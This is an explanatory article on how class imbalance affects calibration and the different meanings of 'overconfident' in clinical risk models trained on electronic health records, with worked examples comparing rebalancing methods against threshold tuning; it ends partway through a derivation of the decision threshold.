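# Class Imbalance and Overconfident Risk Predictions from Electronic Health Records

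## Risk models built from health records, and three meanings of overconfidence

An electronic health record is the file in which a hospital or general practice keeps a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, procedures and visits, with their dates. Researchers train risk models on many thousands of these files. A risk model takes a patient's record and returns a predicted risk, which is the probability that the patient will have a particular event, such as heart failure or death, within a stated time. Most patients in the data never have the event. The share who do is called the event fraction, and the data have class imbalance when this fraction is far from one half.

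Researchers disagree about how class imbalance affects predicted risks and what to do about it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because different papers use the word "overconfident" for different faults.

### From a record to a prediction task

A patient's health record can contain thousands of entries. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) released the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients, without the free-text notes. These histories hold 41.6 million entries from 921,499 visits, an average of about 6,200 entries per patient. Other collections cover a single kind of care. *Robustness and Scalability Of Machine Learning for Imbalanced Clinical Data* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) used one database of roughly 425,000 emergency department stays in Boston, with triage measurements, vital signs, medications and discharge diagnoses, and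 another of about 200,000 intensive-care stays from hospitals across the United States.

To turn health records into a prediction task, an analyst picks a moment in each patient's history, gives the model only the data from before it, and searches the later data for the outcome. *CEHR-BERT* (2021) divides the timeline into three windows: an observation window supplies the inputs, a prediction window shows whether the outcome occurred, and a hold-off window keeps traces of the outcome out of the inputs.

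Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) use death in hospital as a worked example in *ACES*, a software tool for writing such definitions. Each admission triggers one prediction, based on everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission. The patient must have at least five entries in that part of the record and still be alive and in hospital at 48 hours. The tool then finds whichever comes first, death or discharge, and counts death as the event and discharge as the non-event.

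Other studies set the cutoff at different times. *PORTER* (2026) makes most of its predictions at 23:59 on the day of admission and excludes any admission in which death, discharge or the outcome has happened by then. Li, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Bayesian Gaussian processes for uncertainty estimation in electronic health records*, used British primary-care records to predict whether a patient would receive a first diagnosis of heart failure, diabetes or depression within six months.

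Such rules help make events rare. A window of hours or months leaves little time for the outcome to occur, and the exclusions remove patients who have already had it. In the *EHRSHOT* test data, 20 of 2,243 predictions about a new diagnosis of lupus have a positive answer (0.9%), against 85 of 2,037 for transfer to intensive care (4%) and 552 of 2,195 for a long hospital stay (25%). The same patients can also give a mild or severe imbalance, depending on what the analyst counts. In the task on low blood sugar, 356 of 1,970 patients (18%) have at least one low result, but the task requires a prediction for every blood test, and only 783 of 100,568 tests (0.8%) are low.

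The event fraction therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices. It is 8.3% in the heart failure data of Li and colleagues, which count every eligible patient who ever received the diagnosis as an event. The chance that a person visiting a doctor's surgery today will develop heart failure in the next six months must be far lower. Small differences in the rules for defining patient groups also add up. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to reconstruct the patient groups of published studies that used one intensive-care database. More than half could not be reliably reconstructed, and group sizes were off by as much as 25%.

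### A model that is 99% accurate and useless

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have the event, and a model gives every patient a predicted risk of 1%. A clinic treats patients as high risk if their predicted risk is at or above a chosen decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this model classifies nobody as high risk, which is correct for the 99,000 patients without the event, so its accuracy is 99%. It is also calibrated on average, since it predicts 1,000 events in total and 1,000 occur. But because every patient has the same predicted risk, a clinician can't use the model to identify who is more likely to have the event. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same example, and *Tipping the Balance* (2026) calls this sort of accuracy "deceptively high".

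The risk threshold for treatment need not be 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that it should depend on the harms of each kind of mistake. For instance, a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Suppose a better model sorts the same patients into three groups. It gives 5,000 patients a risk of 10% (500 events), 15,000 a risk of 2% (300 events) and the remaining 80,000 a risk of 0.25% (200 events). At a threshold of 5%, the clinic flags only the top group. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event that the clinic flags, is 500 of 1,000, or 50%. Specificity, the share of patients without the event that it does not flag, is 94,500 of 99,000, or 95%. Accuracy is also 95%, which is lower than the useless model's.

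Three other measures do not depend on one threshold:

- **AUROC**, a measure of discrimination, is the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.83. The useless model scores 0.5, the value for guessing.
- **Precision-recall area** summarises, over all thresholds, the trade between sensitivity (also called recall) and precision, the share of flagged patients who have the event. At the 5% threshold precision is 10%. The area is about 0.064, against 0.01 for the useless model.
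- **The Brier score** is the average squared distance between predicted risk and outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. Lower is better. The better model scores 0.0094 and the useless one 0.0099, a gap that a reader could easily take for nothing.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the frequency of the event among patients given those risks. Its two standard summaries use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and come from fitting two small regressions to patients the model has not seen:

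log-odds of the event = a + predicted log-odds

log-odds of the event = a′ + b × predicted log-odds

If the calibration intercept, a, is negative, the predictions were too high on average. If the calibration slope, b, is below 1, they were too close to 0 and 1. The model that gives everyone 1% has an intercept of 0 and no defined slope, because its predictions never vary.

The table shows these measures for the three-group model and three distorted copies of it. The "too high" copy triples every patient's odds, and the "too low" copy divides them by three. The "too extreme" copy spreads the log-odds 50% further apart while keeping the expected number of events at 1,000.

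| | Calibrated | Too high | Too low | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk given to 5,000 patients (500 events) | 10% | 25% | 3.6% | 15% |
| Risk given to 15,000 patients (300 events) | 2% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Risk given to 80,000 patients (200 events) | 0.25% | 0.75% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
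| Patients flagged at a 5% threshold | 5,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

All four copies rank the patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But a clinic would treat four times as many people as it meant to with one copy, and no one with another.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Ten of every 100 patients with a calibrated risk of 10% will have the event, but the model cannot identify which ten. This data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty in the literature) remains however many patients the developers add to the training data. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation a doctor might use for a five-year risk of death of 0.3: of 100 people like you, we expect 70 to be alive and 30 to have died.

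Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) concerns how far the 10% figure would have moved if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size. In the running example, the figure is based on 5,000 patients with 500 events, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 11%. With a hundredth of the data and the same 1% event fraction in the whole dataset, it would be based on 50 patients with five events, and the interval would run from about 4% to 21%.

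Riley and colleagues made this comparison with real patients. They built one model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 40,830 people, of whom 2,851 died, and a second from a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. They then refitted each model 10,000 times on resampled data and examined the predictions for the same five individuals. The small-sample model gave one of them a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which ranges from fairly low risk to very high. The imbalance was again the same in both datasets, with about 7% of patients dying.

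The two kinds of uncertainty are less separate than their definitions suggest. In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a review of 30 studies, Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022) point out that noisy data also make it harder to find the right model, and that developers can reduce model uncertainty by adding new kinds of input as well as new patients.

### Three faults under one word

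**Underestimated risk for patients who go on to have the event.** Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, reported that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate probabilities for the rare class. The "too low" copy in the table has this fault.

A model can be called overconfident because its predicted risks are too low. This usage comes from deep learning, where "confidence" often means the probability that the predicted label is right (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*). A patient with a predicted risk of 1% gets the label "no event" with 99% confidence, so if the event happens, the model was confident and wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, use "overconfident" in roughly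 this way. They trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from records and chest X-rays, and found good calibration overall but overconfident predictions for the rarer conditions.

Lechuga López and colleagues estimate their class-specific calibration error among patients grouped by their true condition, and any model will score poorly on that test when events are rare. In the running example, the perfectly calibrated model gives the 1,000 patients who have the event an average predicted risk of 5.7%, although all of them have it. Nobody could have identified these patients in advance, and the model's predictions matched the event frequency in every group of patients given the same prediction. A low predicted risk for a patient who later has the event therefore does not prove that the model underestimated the risk. Proving that requires showing that the event occurs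 more often than predicted among patients who received the same prediction. At least part of the reported overconfidence for rare conditions would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model.

**Overestimated risk for patients flagged as high risk.** *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting model output, defines overconfidence as predicting a high probability when the true probability is low. This is nearly the opposite of the problem Wallace and Dahabreh describe. In the paper's experiment, predictions for the rare class tended towards overconfidence as imbalance grew, and resampling the training data to balance the classes made the predictions worse.

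The direction of the error seems to depend on the type of model and on how its developers handled the imbalance. Lyu and colleagues found errors in both directions in one set of simulations. Without adjustment, their classifier missed more of the rare class as that class became rarer. After they moved the decision boundary to even out the two error rates, the predicted probabilities were too high, and the inflation grew with the imbalance. Decision trees can overestimate probabilities even without such an adjustment. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) quotes earlier papers saying that models "underestimate", "ignore" or "neglect" the minority class, but reports simulations in which a tree's average predicted probability exceeded the true average by up to 23%.

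Medical statisticians often mean a mixture of the two faults. Van Calster and colleagues call predictions "too confident" when the calibration slope is below 1, so that the highest predicted risks are too high and the lowest too low. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) uses "over-confident" in the same sense to describe the slopes that a form of logistic regression produced in small samples. The "too extreme" copy in the table is overconfident by this definition, because it predicts 750 events in the top group, where 500 occur, and about 50 in the bottom group, where 200 occur.

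**Understated uncertainty.** A model is overconfident in this sense when the interval around a predicted risk is narrower than the data justify. If the model built on a hundredth of the data in the running example had still given an interval of 9% to 11%, it would have been overconfident even if 10% was exactly right. According to *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, the methods medical researchers mostly use to estimate model uncertainty, such as comparing the predictions of several networks, tend to underestimate it.

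A model can have one of these faults without the others. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. The calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93, so the risks were too low almost throughout, but their spread was about right. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for a model of death in intensive care, which was trained and recalibrated on one database and then tested on patients from another. In those patients, the intercept was −0.08, so the average risk was nearly right, but the slope was 0.72, which means the risks were too spread out, a fault that checking only the average would have missed.

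A model's uncertainty can be understated even when its results are good on every other measure. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* examined cardiovascular risk models in English primary care and varied defensible choices, such as which patient characteristics to include and how to treat missing data. Individual patients' predicted risks changed greatly, but the usual population-level measures did not detect this instability. If the results are scaled up to England, the choice of model could misclassify 3.8 million patients as needing a statin. Conversely, an interval can reflect sampling variation accurately and still lie too high or too low, which is why Riley and colleagues insist that developers aim for good calibration before they quantify uncertainty.

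A single paper sometimes uses more than one meaning of overconfidence. Li and colleagues call predictions overconfident when the model gives its chosen label a high probability but is wrong. They also criticize some of their models for being too certain about positive predictions, by which they mean that the intervals around the calibration curve are narrow. A method could well improve one of these without changing the other, so when a paper reports that a method reduces overconfidence, the reader has to check what the authors measured.

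### Four views

Developers who worry most about missed events tend to blame class imbalance in the training data. Brima and Atemkeng warn that imbalance can produce models that do well on the common outcome but fail on the rare one, where a correct prediction would matter most. Their remedy is rebalancing, which means changing the class proportions or class weights used in training.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues disagree that class imbalance is a problem in itself. They argue that a model trained on the original data can give sound risk estimates if the sample is large enough, and that a clinic that misses too many events should lower its decision threshold.

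A third group thinks a single number is never enough and wants each patient's prediction to come with an uncertainty interval. Riley and colleagues argue that everyone who has to judge a model needs this interval, though they do not think doctors should always pass it on to patients. A fourth group wants a guarantee and uses conformal prediction, which gives each patient a prediction set, the list of outcomes the method does not rule out, and controls how often that list misses the true outcome. Advocates want the guarantee to hold separately for patients with and without the event, because if 1% of patients have the event, a method could miss every one of them and still have an overall error rate of only 1%.

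These views differ on whether imbalance is harmful in itself or only tends to come with too few events, and on what a model is for. Someone who needs a label for each patient can accept distorted risks if the labels are good, but someone who wants to discuss a 10% risk with a patient cannot. The two sides have also often measured different things. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on SMOTE, a popular way of creating synthetic patients with the event, found that none of the method papers it covered had measured calibration. Finally, the views differ on which patients the errors should be fair to. Calibration protects patients who received the same prediction, while a guarantee for each outcome protects those who turn out to have the event, and a model can satisfy either demand while failing the other.

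## The case for rebalancing the training data

Developers usually train a risk model by minimising an average loss. Each patient in the training data adds a penalty, which grows as the predicted risk p moves away from the patient's outcome. The most common penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a patient who had the event and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. Advocates of rebalancing argue that when events are rare, this average is a very poor measure of how well the model predicts risk for the patients who have them.

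### Why events count for so little in the average

Huo, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Density-Aware Personalized Training for Risk Prediction in Imbalanced Medical Data*, write the loss as a sum over classes and conclude that the larger class will dominate it. If N is the number of patients and N_c the number in class c, then

average loss = Σ_c (N_c / N) × (average loss in class c)

With 1,000 events among 100,000 patients, this becomes

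average loss = 0.01 × (average loss for events) + 0.99 × (average loss for non-events)

An improvement for non-events therefore counts 99 times as much as an equal improvement for events.

Suppose training starts with a predicted risk of 50% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.693. Lowering every risk to 1% cuts the average to 0.056, even though the loss for events rises from 0.69 to 4.61. The three-group model in the running example, which sorts patients usefully, has an average loss of 0.045. So about 98% of the improvement comes from lowering everyone's predicted risk to the same value, which doesn't help a clinician identify who is at risk.

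Neural networks do seem to learn in this order. According to *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), they begin by learning one constant prediction for everybody, which favours the common class. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, explain why. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and this direction is the sum of a part from each class. Francazi and colleagues show that a small step is certain to lower the loss for events only if

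1 + C × cos(α) > 0

where α is the angle between the two parts and C is the size of the non-events' part divided by the size of the events' part. If the parts are equally large, the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If C is 99, it fails at any angle above about 90.6 degrees, so in almost any conflict between the classes the events lose. In an experiment with a ratio of 60 to 1, the network recognised every example of the common class within the first pass through the data, and none of the rare class.

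Most developers train on small random batches of patients, which makes this worse. At an event fraction of 1%, slightly more than half of all batches of 64 patients contain no event. The events' contribution to the direction of each update is then erratic as well as small. Francazi and colleagues explain that oversampling works because it puts more events in each batch, which makes their contribution steadier.

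In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) followed networks through training on 30 public datasets. Specificity on the training data reached at least 99% within three passes, while sensitivity typically fell to zero before it recovered. The networks eventually fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on new data sensitivity was generally lower than specificity. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks memorised the rare examples late in training instead of finding patterns that generalise.

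The early neglect of events may not last. Once every patient has a predicted risk of 1%, the 1,000 events push the shared log-odds up as hard as the 99,000 non-events push it down (1,000 × 0.99 = 99,000 × 0.01). After that, the model can reduce the loss only by telling patients apart. The argument for rebalancing is therefore strongest for models that never get far beyond this point, either because they are too simple or because the developers stop training early. Early stopping is common, and Brima and Atemkeng, for example, used it on their neural networks to prevent overfitting.

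Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, measured the delay in learning rare classes on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10. A standard network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 and the rare ones by step 183. When they weighted the loss by inverse class frequency, the network improved on all four digits together and reached balanced results by step 70. They also analysed a simplified network, in which the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the ratio of class sizes, or ten times as long at 100 to 1. With weights, it takes at most 1.41 times as long, whatever the ratio. After enough training, however, the weighted and unweighted versions reach the same solution. The formula compares learning times across several distinctions, but a model of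 events and non-events has only one to learn, so the formula supports the argument about rare events only by analogy.

### Five ways to give events more weight

*Random undersampling* removes non-events. In the version that Blagus and Lusa (2015) describe in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, the analyst keeps all 1,000 events and draws 1,000 non-events at random, without replacement. The model trains quickly on these 2,000 patients but doesn't use the data from the other 98,000.

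*Random oversampling* repeats events instead. The analyst draws 99,000 records with replacement from the 1,000 events and combines them with the 99,000 non-events. Each patient with the event now appears 99 times on average. This method discards no records, but the data still contain only 1,000 different events, and a flexible model can memorise them.

SMOTE tries to avoid this by inventing new patients. It picks a patient with the event, x_i, finds the five most similar patients who also had the event, chooses one of them at random, x_j, and creates

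x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient who died had a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L and a creatinine of 100 µmol/L, and a similar patient who died had values of 4.0 and 180. If λ comes out as 0.25, the synthetic patient has

lactate = 2.0 + 0.25 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 2.5 mmol/L

creatinine = 100 + 0.25 × (180 − 100) = 120 µmol/L

and SMOTE records this patient as a death. Balancing the running example takes 98,000 such patients.

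SMOTE relies on the assumption that a patient whose data fall between those of two patients who died would also have died. This is plausible if the two had the same illness and similar results. But Huo and colleagues point out that patients become high-risk for different reasons, such as kidney failure or respiratory distress, and are scattered across the data. When events are few, the "nearest" neighbour may have a different illness, and the point between the two may not resemble any real high-risk patient. Interpolating yes-or-no entries is also a problem, because a quarter of a diabetes diagnosis is meaningless, though a variant called SMOTE-NC exists for such data. Blagus and Lusa also cite evidence that SMOTE does worse than random undersampling when variables greatly outnumber patients.

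*Class weights* change the loss and leave the data as it is. Brima and Atemkeng give the usual formula, w_c = N / (K × N_c), where K is the number of classes. In the running example, each event gets a weight of 100,000 / (2 × 1,000) = 50 and each non-event about 0.505, so each class has half of the total weight. This weight ratio of 99 has the same effect on the average loss as repeating every event 99 times. A gentler scheme, the "effective number of samples", assumes that each additional patient from a class adds less information than the one before. It replaces N_c with (1 − β^N_c) / (1 − β), where the analyst chooses β. With β = 0.9999, an event weighs about 10.5 times as much as a non-event instead of 99 times.

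*Focal loss* gives less weight to patients whose outcome the model already predicts well. If q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. Setting γ = 2 multiplies the loss by 0.0001 for a non-event with a predicted risk of 1% (q = 0.99) and by 0.98 for an event with the same predicted risk (q = 0.01). The formula has no class term, but when events are rare, nearly all the easy patients are non-events, so it mainly reduces the loss from non-events.

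### What focal loss does to predicted risks

Unlike focal loss, cross-entropy is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted risk equals the true risk. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) gives the example of 100 identical cases, 80 of them positive. Cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.62. By the same calculation, focal loss would predict about 31%, 19% and 10% for the true risks of 10%, 2% and 0.25% in the running example. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a clinic with a 5% threshold would flag all 100,000 of them.

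Trained networks do better than this arithmetic suggests. The same paper reports that networks trained with focal loss give quite well-calibrated probabilities on test data. A likely reason is that large networks tend to make predictions too close to 0 and 1, and focal loss makes them less extreme. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes this effect as a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the possible outcomes.

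Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but nothing ensures that they will. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss can make a classifier either underconfident or overconfident. *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) proposes a modified loss because the original may cause underconfidence. *AdaFocal* (2022) tested several values of γ on a standard image dataset with ten equally common classes and found that none gave the best calibration at every level of confidence. When an event is rare, pulling predictions towards the middle raises nearly every predicted risk, so good calibration on balanced image data is weak evidence of good calibration for hospital patients.

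### Resampling before the split

Analysts must set the test patients aside before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by memorizing them. Blagus and Lusa simulated 1,000 patients with random inputs unrelated to the outcome, so the true AUROC was 0.5. Oversampling before the split produced an AUROC of 0.80, and SMOTE, with five new patients for each real event, produced 0.71. When they resampled only the training set, both methods produced 0.50. In real gene-expression data on breast cancer relapse, applying SMOTE before the split rather than after it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.91.

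*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* estimates from a random sample that 37% of papers applying SMOTE make the mistake of resampling the whole dataset before splitting it. A reported gain from oversampling is therefore weak evidence unless the paper reports when the resampling took place.

### How models cope as events become rarer

If the argument from the training loss is right, performance should fall as imbalance grows, and fall further in models that learn by gradient descent. Brima and Atemkeng tested this on their emergency and intensive-care data. They compared decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the last) and two neural networks, TabNet and their own smaller TabResNet. They trained each model without weights and with three weighting schemes, and repeated every experiment ten times. They varied the imbalance by changing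 the minimum number of patients an outcome needed to stay in the data.

Performance fell steadily as imbalance grew, gradually for the tree-based models and more sharply for the neural networks. XGBoost ranked best on both databases. But the design can't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of task difficulty. Many of the tasks had several possible outcomes, such as the diagnosis at discharge, and keeping the rarer diagnoses made the data more imbalanced but also gave the model more diagnoses to choose from. The main measure was a weighted F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision. "Weighted" usually means that classes count in proportion to their size. If so, the rarest outcomes barely affect the score, but the formula in the paper is a plain average over classes.

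Weighting mattered less than the type of model. Unweighted models often matched those with inverse-frequency or median-frequency weights, and sometimes beat them. Brima and Atemkeng suggest that tree ensembles already handle imbalance through the way they split the data, and that very large weights on tiny classes amplify noise. The milder effective-number weights were never worse than the other two schemes. These results support the claim that imbalance is associated with poor performance, but give little support to full rebalancing as a remedy.

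### A comparison with tuned thresholds

*A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for this view. For each model, with and without rebalancing, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate validation data, then measured F1 on test data. Any gain from rebalancing therefore has to come from more than a better threshold. Many earlier studies labelled patients at a threshold of 0.5, which almost guarantees that rebalancing will look good.

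The experiments used three public datasets. One, from the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, has 34,472 patients, of whom 6.6% died. Another consists of sentences from medical case reports, about 9% of which describe an adverse effect of a drug. The third consists of bone X-rays, with cases removed until about one in six belonged to the rarer class. The experiments compared training without any correction for imbalance with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE (for the intensive-care data only), class weights and, for neural networks, training directly on a smooth approximation of F1. The table gives the mean F1 over five runs and the spread between runs.

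| Data and model | Untreated | Oversampling | Class weights | Direct F1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: logistic regression | 0.677 | 0.617 | 0.590 | not tested |
| Deaths: random forest | 0.755 ± 0.012 | 0.764 ± 0.031 | 0.770 ± 0.006 | not tested |
| Deaths: neural network | 0.718 ± 0.031 | 0.725 ± 0.017 | 0.705 ± 0.005 | 0.688 ± 0.023 |
| Text: BiLSTM, an older network | 0.567 ± 0.026 | 0.565 ± 0.014 | 0.551 ± 0.010 | 0.450 ± 0.082 |
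| Text: BERT, a pretrained language model | 0.743 ± 0.030 | 0.780 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.024 | 0.781 ± 0.011 |
| X-rays: DenseNet | 0.750 ± 0.010 | 0.755 ± 0.014 | 0.741 ± 0.014 | 0.734 ± 0.017 |
| X-rays: DINOv2, a pretrained image model | 0.725 ± 0.012 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.727 ± 0.023 | 0.733 ± 0.005 |

Chen and colleagues found that undersampling lowered F1 for every model, and SMOTE lowered it for every model they tried it on. Every kind of rebalancing made logistic regression worse. They conclude that oversampling and class weights help powerful models "consistently", but only three gains in the table exceed the spread between runs: class weights with the random forest, and oversampling and direct F1 training with BERT. The gain from oversampling with BERT is 0.037, just above the spread of 0.032.

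Even these gains need careful interpretation. Logistic regression gave identical results in all five runs, which suggests that the split between training and test patients never changed. If so, the spread across runs reflects randomness in training but not the chance selection of the 226 deaths in the test set. The random forest's F1 rose with class weights because there were fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity fell from 0.818 to 0.792, about six fewer deaths caught, which is the opposite of what people want when they rebalance to miss fewer events.

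The results for BERT support rebalancing better. Oversampling raised its sensitivity from 0.707 to 0.768 with almost no change in precision, so it found about ten more of the 171 drug-effect sentences in the test set. But its AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.953, which means it ranked the sentences slightly less well overall. Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results cannot show whether any of these models would give a patient a believable risk.

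How far to rebalance is a separate choice, and full balance may be too much. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Predictive Modeling through Model Complexity-Driven Class Proportion Tuning*, trained 26,000 models to predict opioid overdose in 5.2 million patients with opioid prescriptions, of whom 0.9% had an overdose. Full balance would require a weight of about 116 on each event. They tried weights between 1 and 150 and found the best F1 at 25 for one kind of boosted trees, 35 for another, and 57 and 70 for neural networks. For the first kind, F1 was 53.1% at a weight of 25, 51.5% at 10 and 51.3% at 100, and the share of patients mislabelled rose from 1.4% at a weight of 10 to 6.5% at 100. Liu and colleagues regard the weight as a way to trade one measure for another, and do not claim that it produces a strictly better model.

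### Would a lower threshold have done the same?

Results from a Singapore hospital group's diabetes registry seem at first to strongly support rebalancing. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* (Tan, Quan and colleagues, 2024) used the 2019 records of 100,500 patients with type 2 diabetes to predict who would spend many days in hospital or make many emergency visits the following year. About 8% spent at least 7 days in hospital, 2% spent at least 30 days, and 0.14% made ten or more emergency visits. Tan and colleagues trained seven types of model on the original data, found that the models labelled almost every patient a non-case, judged them "not useful" and dropped them.

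After random oversampling, four of the model types, including logistic regression, consistently reached an AUROC above 0.80 and a sensitivity above 0.60. The results held up on patients from the next two years. Tan and colleagues concluded that correcting the imbalance was critical.

The same paper, however, reports similar AUROCs with and without oversampling, so the models trained without it evidently ranked patients about as well. The paper mentions no choice of threshold, so the labels presumably come from the usual default of 50%. When only 2% of patients have the event, hardly any should have a predicted risk above that. The calibrated three-group model in the running example would also label everyone a non-case at 50%, but at 5% it identifies half of all events. Lowering the threshold would probably have given Tan and colleagues about the same gain in sensitivity without the inflated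 risks that oversampling tends to produce.

In the *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* benchmark, a tuned threshold on untreated data beat SMOTE for random forests and gradient boosting by about 0.04 on the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. The objection also weakens the evidence from the training experiments described above, because low sensitivity at the default threshold is normal for any calibrated model of a rare event and can't by itself show that a network has failed to learn.

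Advocates of rebalancing can reply that changing the decision threshold does not change how a model ranks patients by risk. If the model has learned to recognise patients dying of heart failure but not the smaller number dying of a rare infection, it will rank the second group among the low-risk patients, and no threshold will identify them without also flagging many healthy people. The model can learn the features that distinguish these patients only if its training changes.

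This reply can be tested, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. If rebalancing helps a model learn better features, AUROC should normally rise, and in some settings it does. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* describes a 2019 benchmark of 104 datasets by Kovács, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. But the benchmark included no strong ensemble of trees. In the review's own experiments with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE made no significant difference to AUROC. Chen and colleagues found that no form of rebalancing raised AUROC by more than 0.001.

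Research on deep networks also suggests that class imbalance harms the learned features less than the final classifier, which turns them into predictions. Huo and colleagues cite earlier work to this effect, and they train the feature-extracting layers on both ordinary and balanced batches but the classifier on balanced batches alone. They report better discrimination and Brier skill scores than other methods on heart failure and intensive-care patients, but they also changed the loss function and the penalty for each type of error, so the improvement may not come from the balanced batches. The review describes similar findings for images, where networks learned features at least as well from the original data, and rebalancing helped mainly when researchers retrained the final classifier.

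The argument for rebalancing is most convincing for simple learners, short training runs and datasets with very few events. Mustapha and colleagues found that the number of rare examples mattered as well as their share. In one protein dataset, the rare class made up only 0.9% of the examples but numbered more than 1,290, and the network learned it slowly but did not neglect it at the start of training. In a dataset of bacterial proteins, the rare class made up 2.5% of the examples but numbered only seven, and the network neglected it at the start.

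## The case that too few events, and not imbalance, is the problem

In those two protein datasets, the number of rare examples mattered more than their share. A group of medical statisticians argues that the same is true of clinical risk models. The group includes Maarten van Smeden and Ben Van Calster, who both co-wrote the paper by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. In *Logistic regression for rare events*, Allison (2012) compares three samples with the same 2% event fraction. Twenty events among 1,000 people are a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be enough, and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty.

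### What a free intercept guarantees

The argument starts from logistic regression, which multiplies each of a patient's characteristics by a coefficient and adds up the results:

log-odds of the event = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

The intercept, β₀, raises or lowers everyone's log-odds together. Training looks for the coefficients with the smallest total cross-entropy, and at that minimum a tiny change to any coefficient makes no difference to the loss. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, write out the resulting conditions. For a patient with outcome y (1 or 0) and predicted risk p, the loss changes with the intercept at a rate of p − y. At the minimum these differences must cancel:

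Σ(p − y) = 0, so the sum of the predicted risks = the number of events

In the running example, the predicted risks must therefore add up to 1,000 and average 1%, no matter how much the non-events outnumber the events. If the average were lower, raising the intercept would reduce the loss. A similar condition holds for each yes-or-no predictor. If the model has a coefficient for diabetes, for example, the predicted number of events among patients with diabetes equals the observed number.

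So imbalance alone can't push the average risk down. The guarantee is narrow, since it concerns totals in the training data and doesn't extend to another hospital or to groups that the model leaves out. But it also explains why rebalancing inflates risks. A model fitted to 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events must have an average predicted risk of 50%. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction, which is to subtract

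ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s))]

from the intercept, where τ is the event fraction in the population and s the fraction in the training sample. Here that is ln(99), or about 4.6. Without the correction, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a predicted risk of about 92%.

### A threshold from harms

Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise have the event brings a benefit B, and that treating anyone else does harm H. At a risk of p, treatment is worthwhile on balance if p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the decision threshold t, where

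t / (1 − t) = H / B

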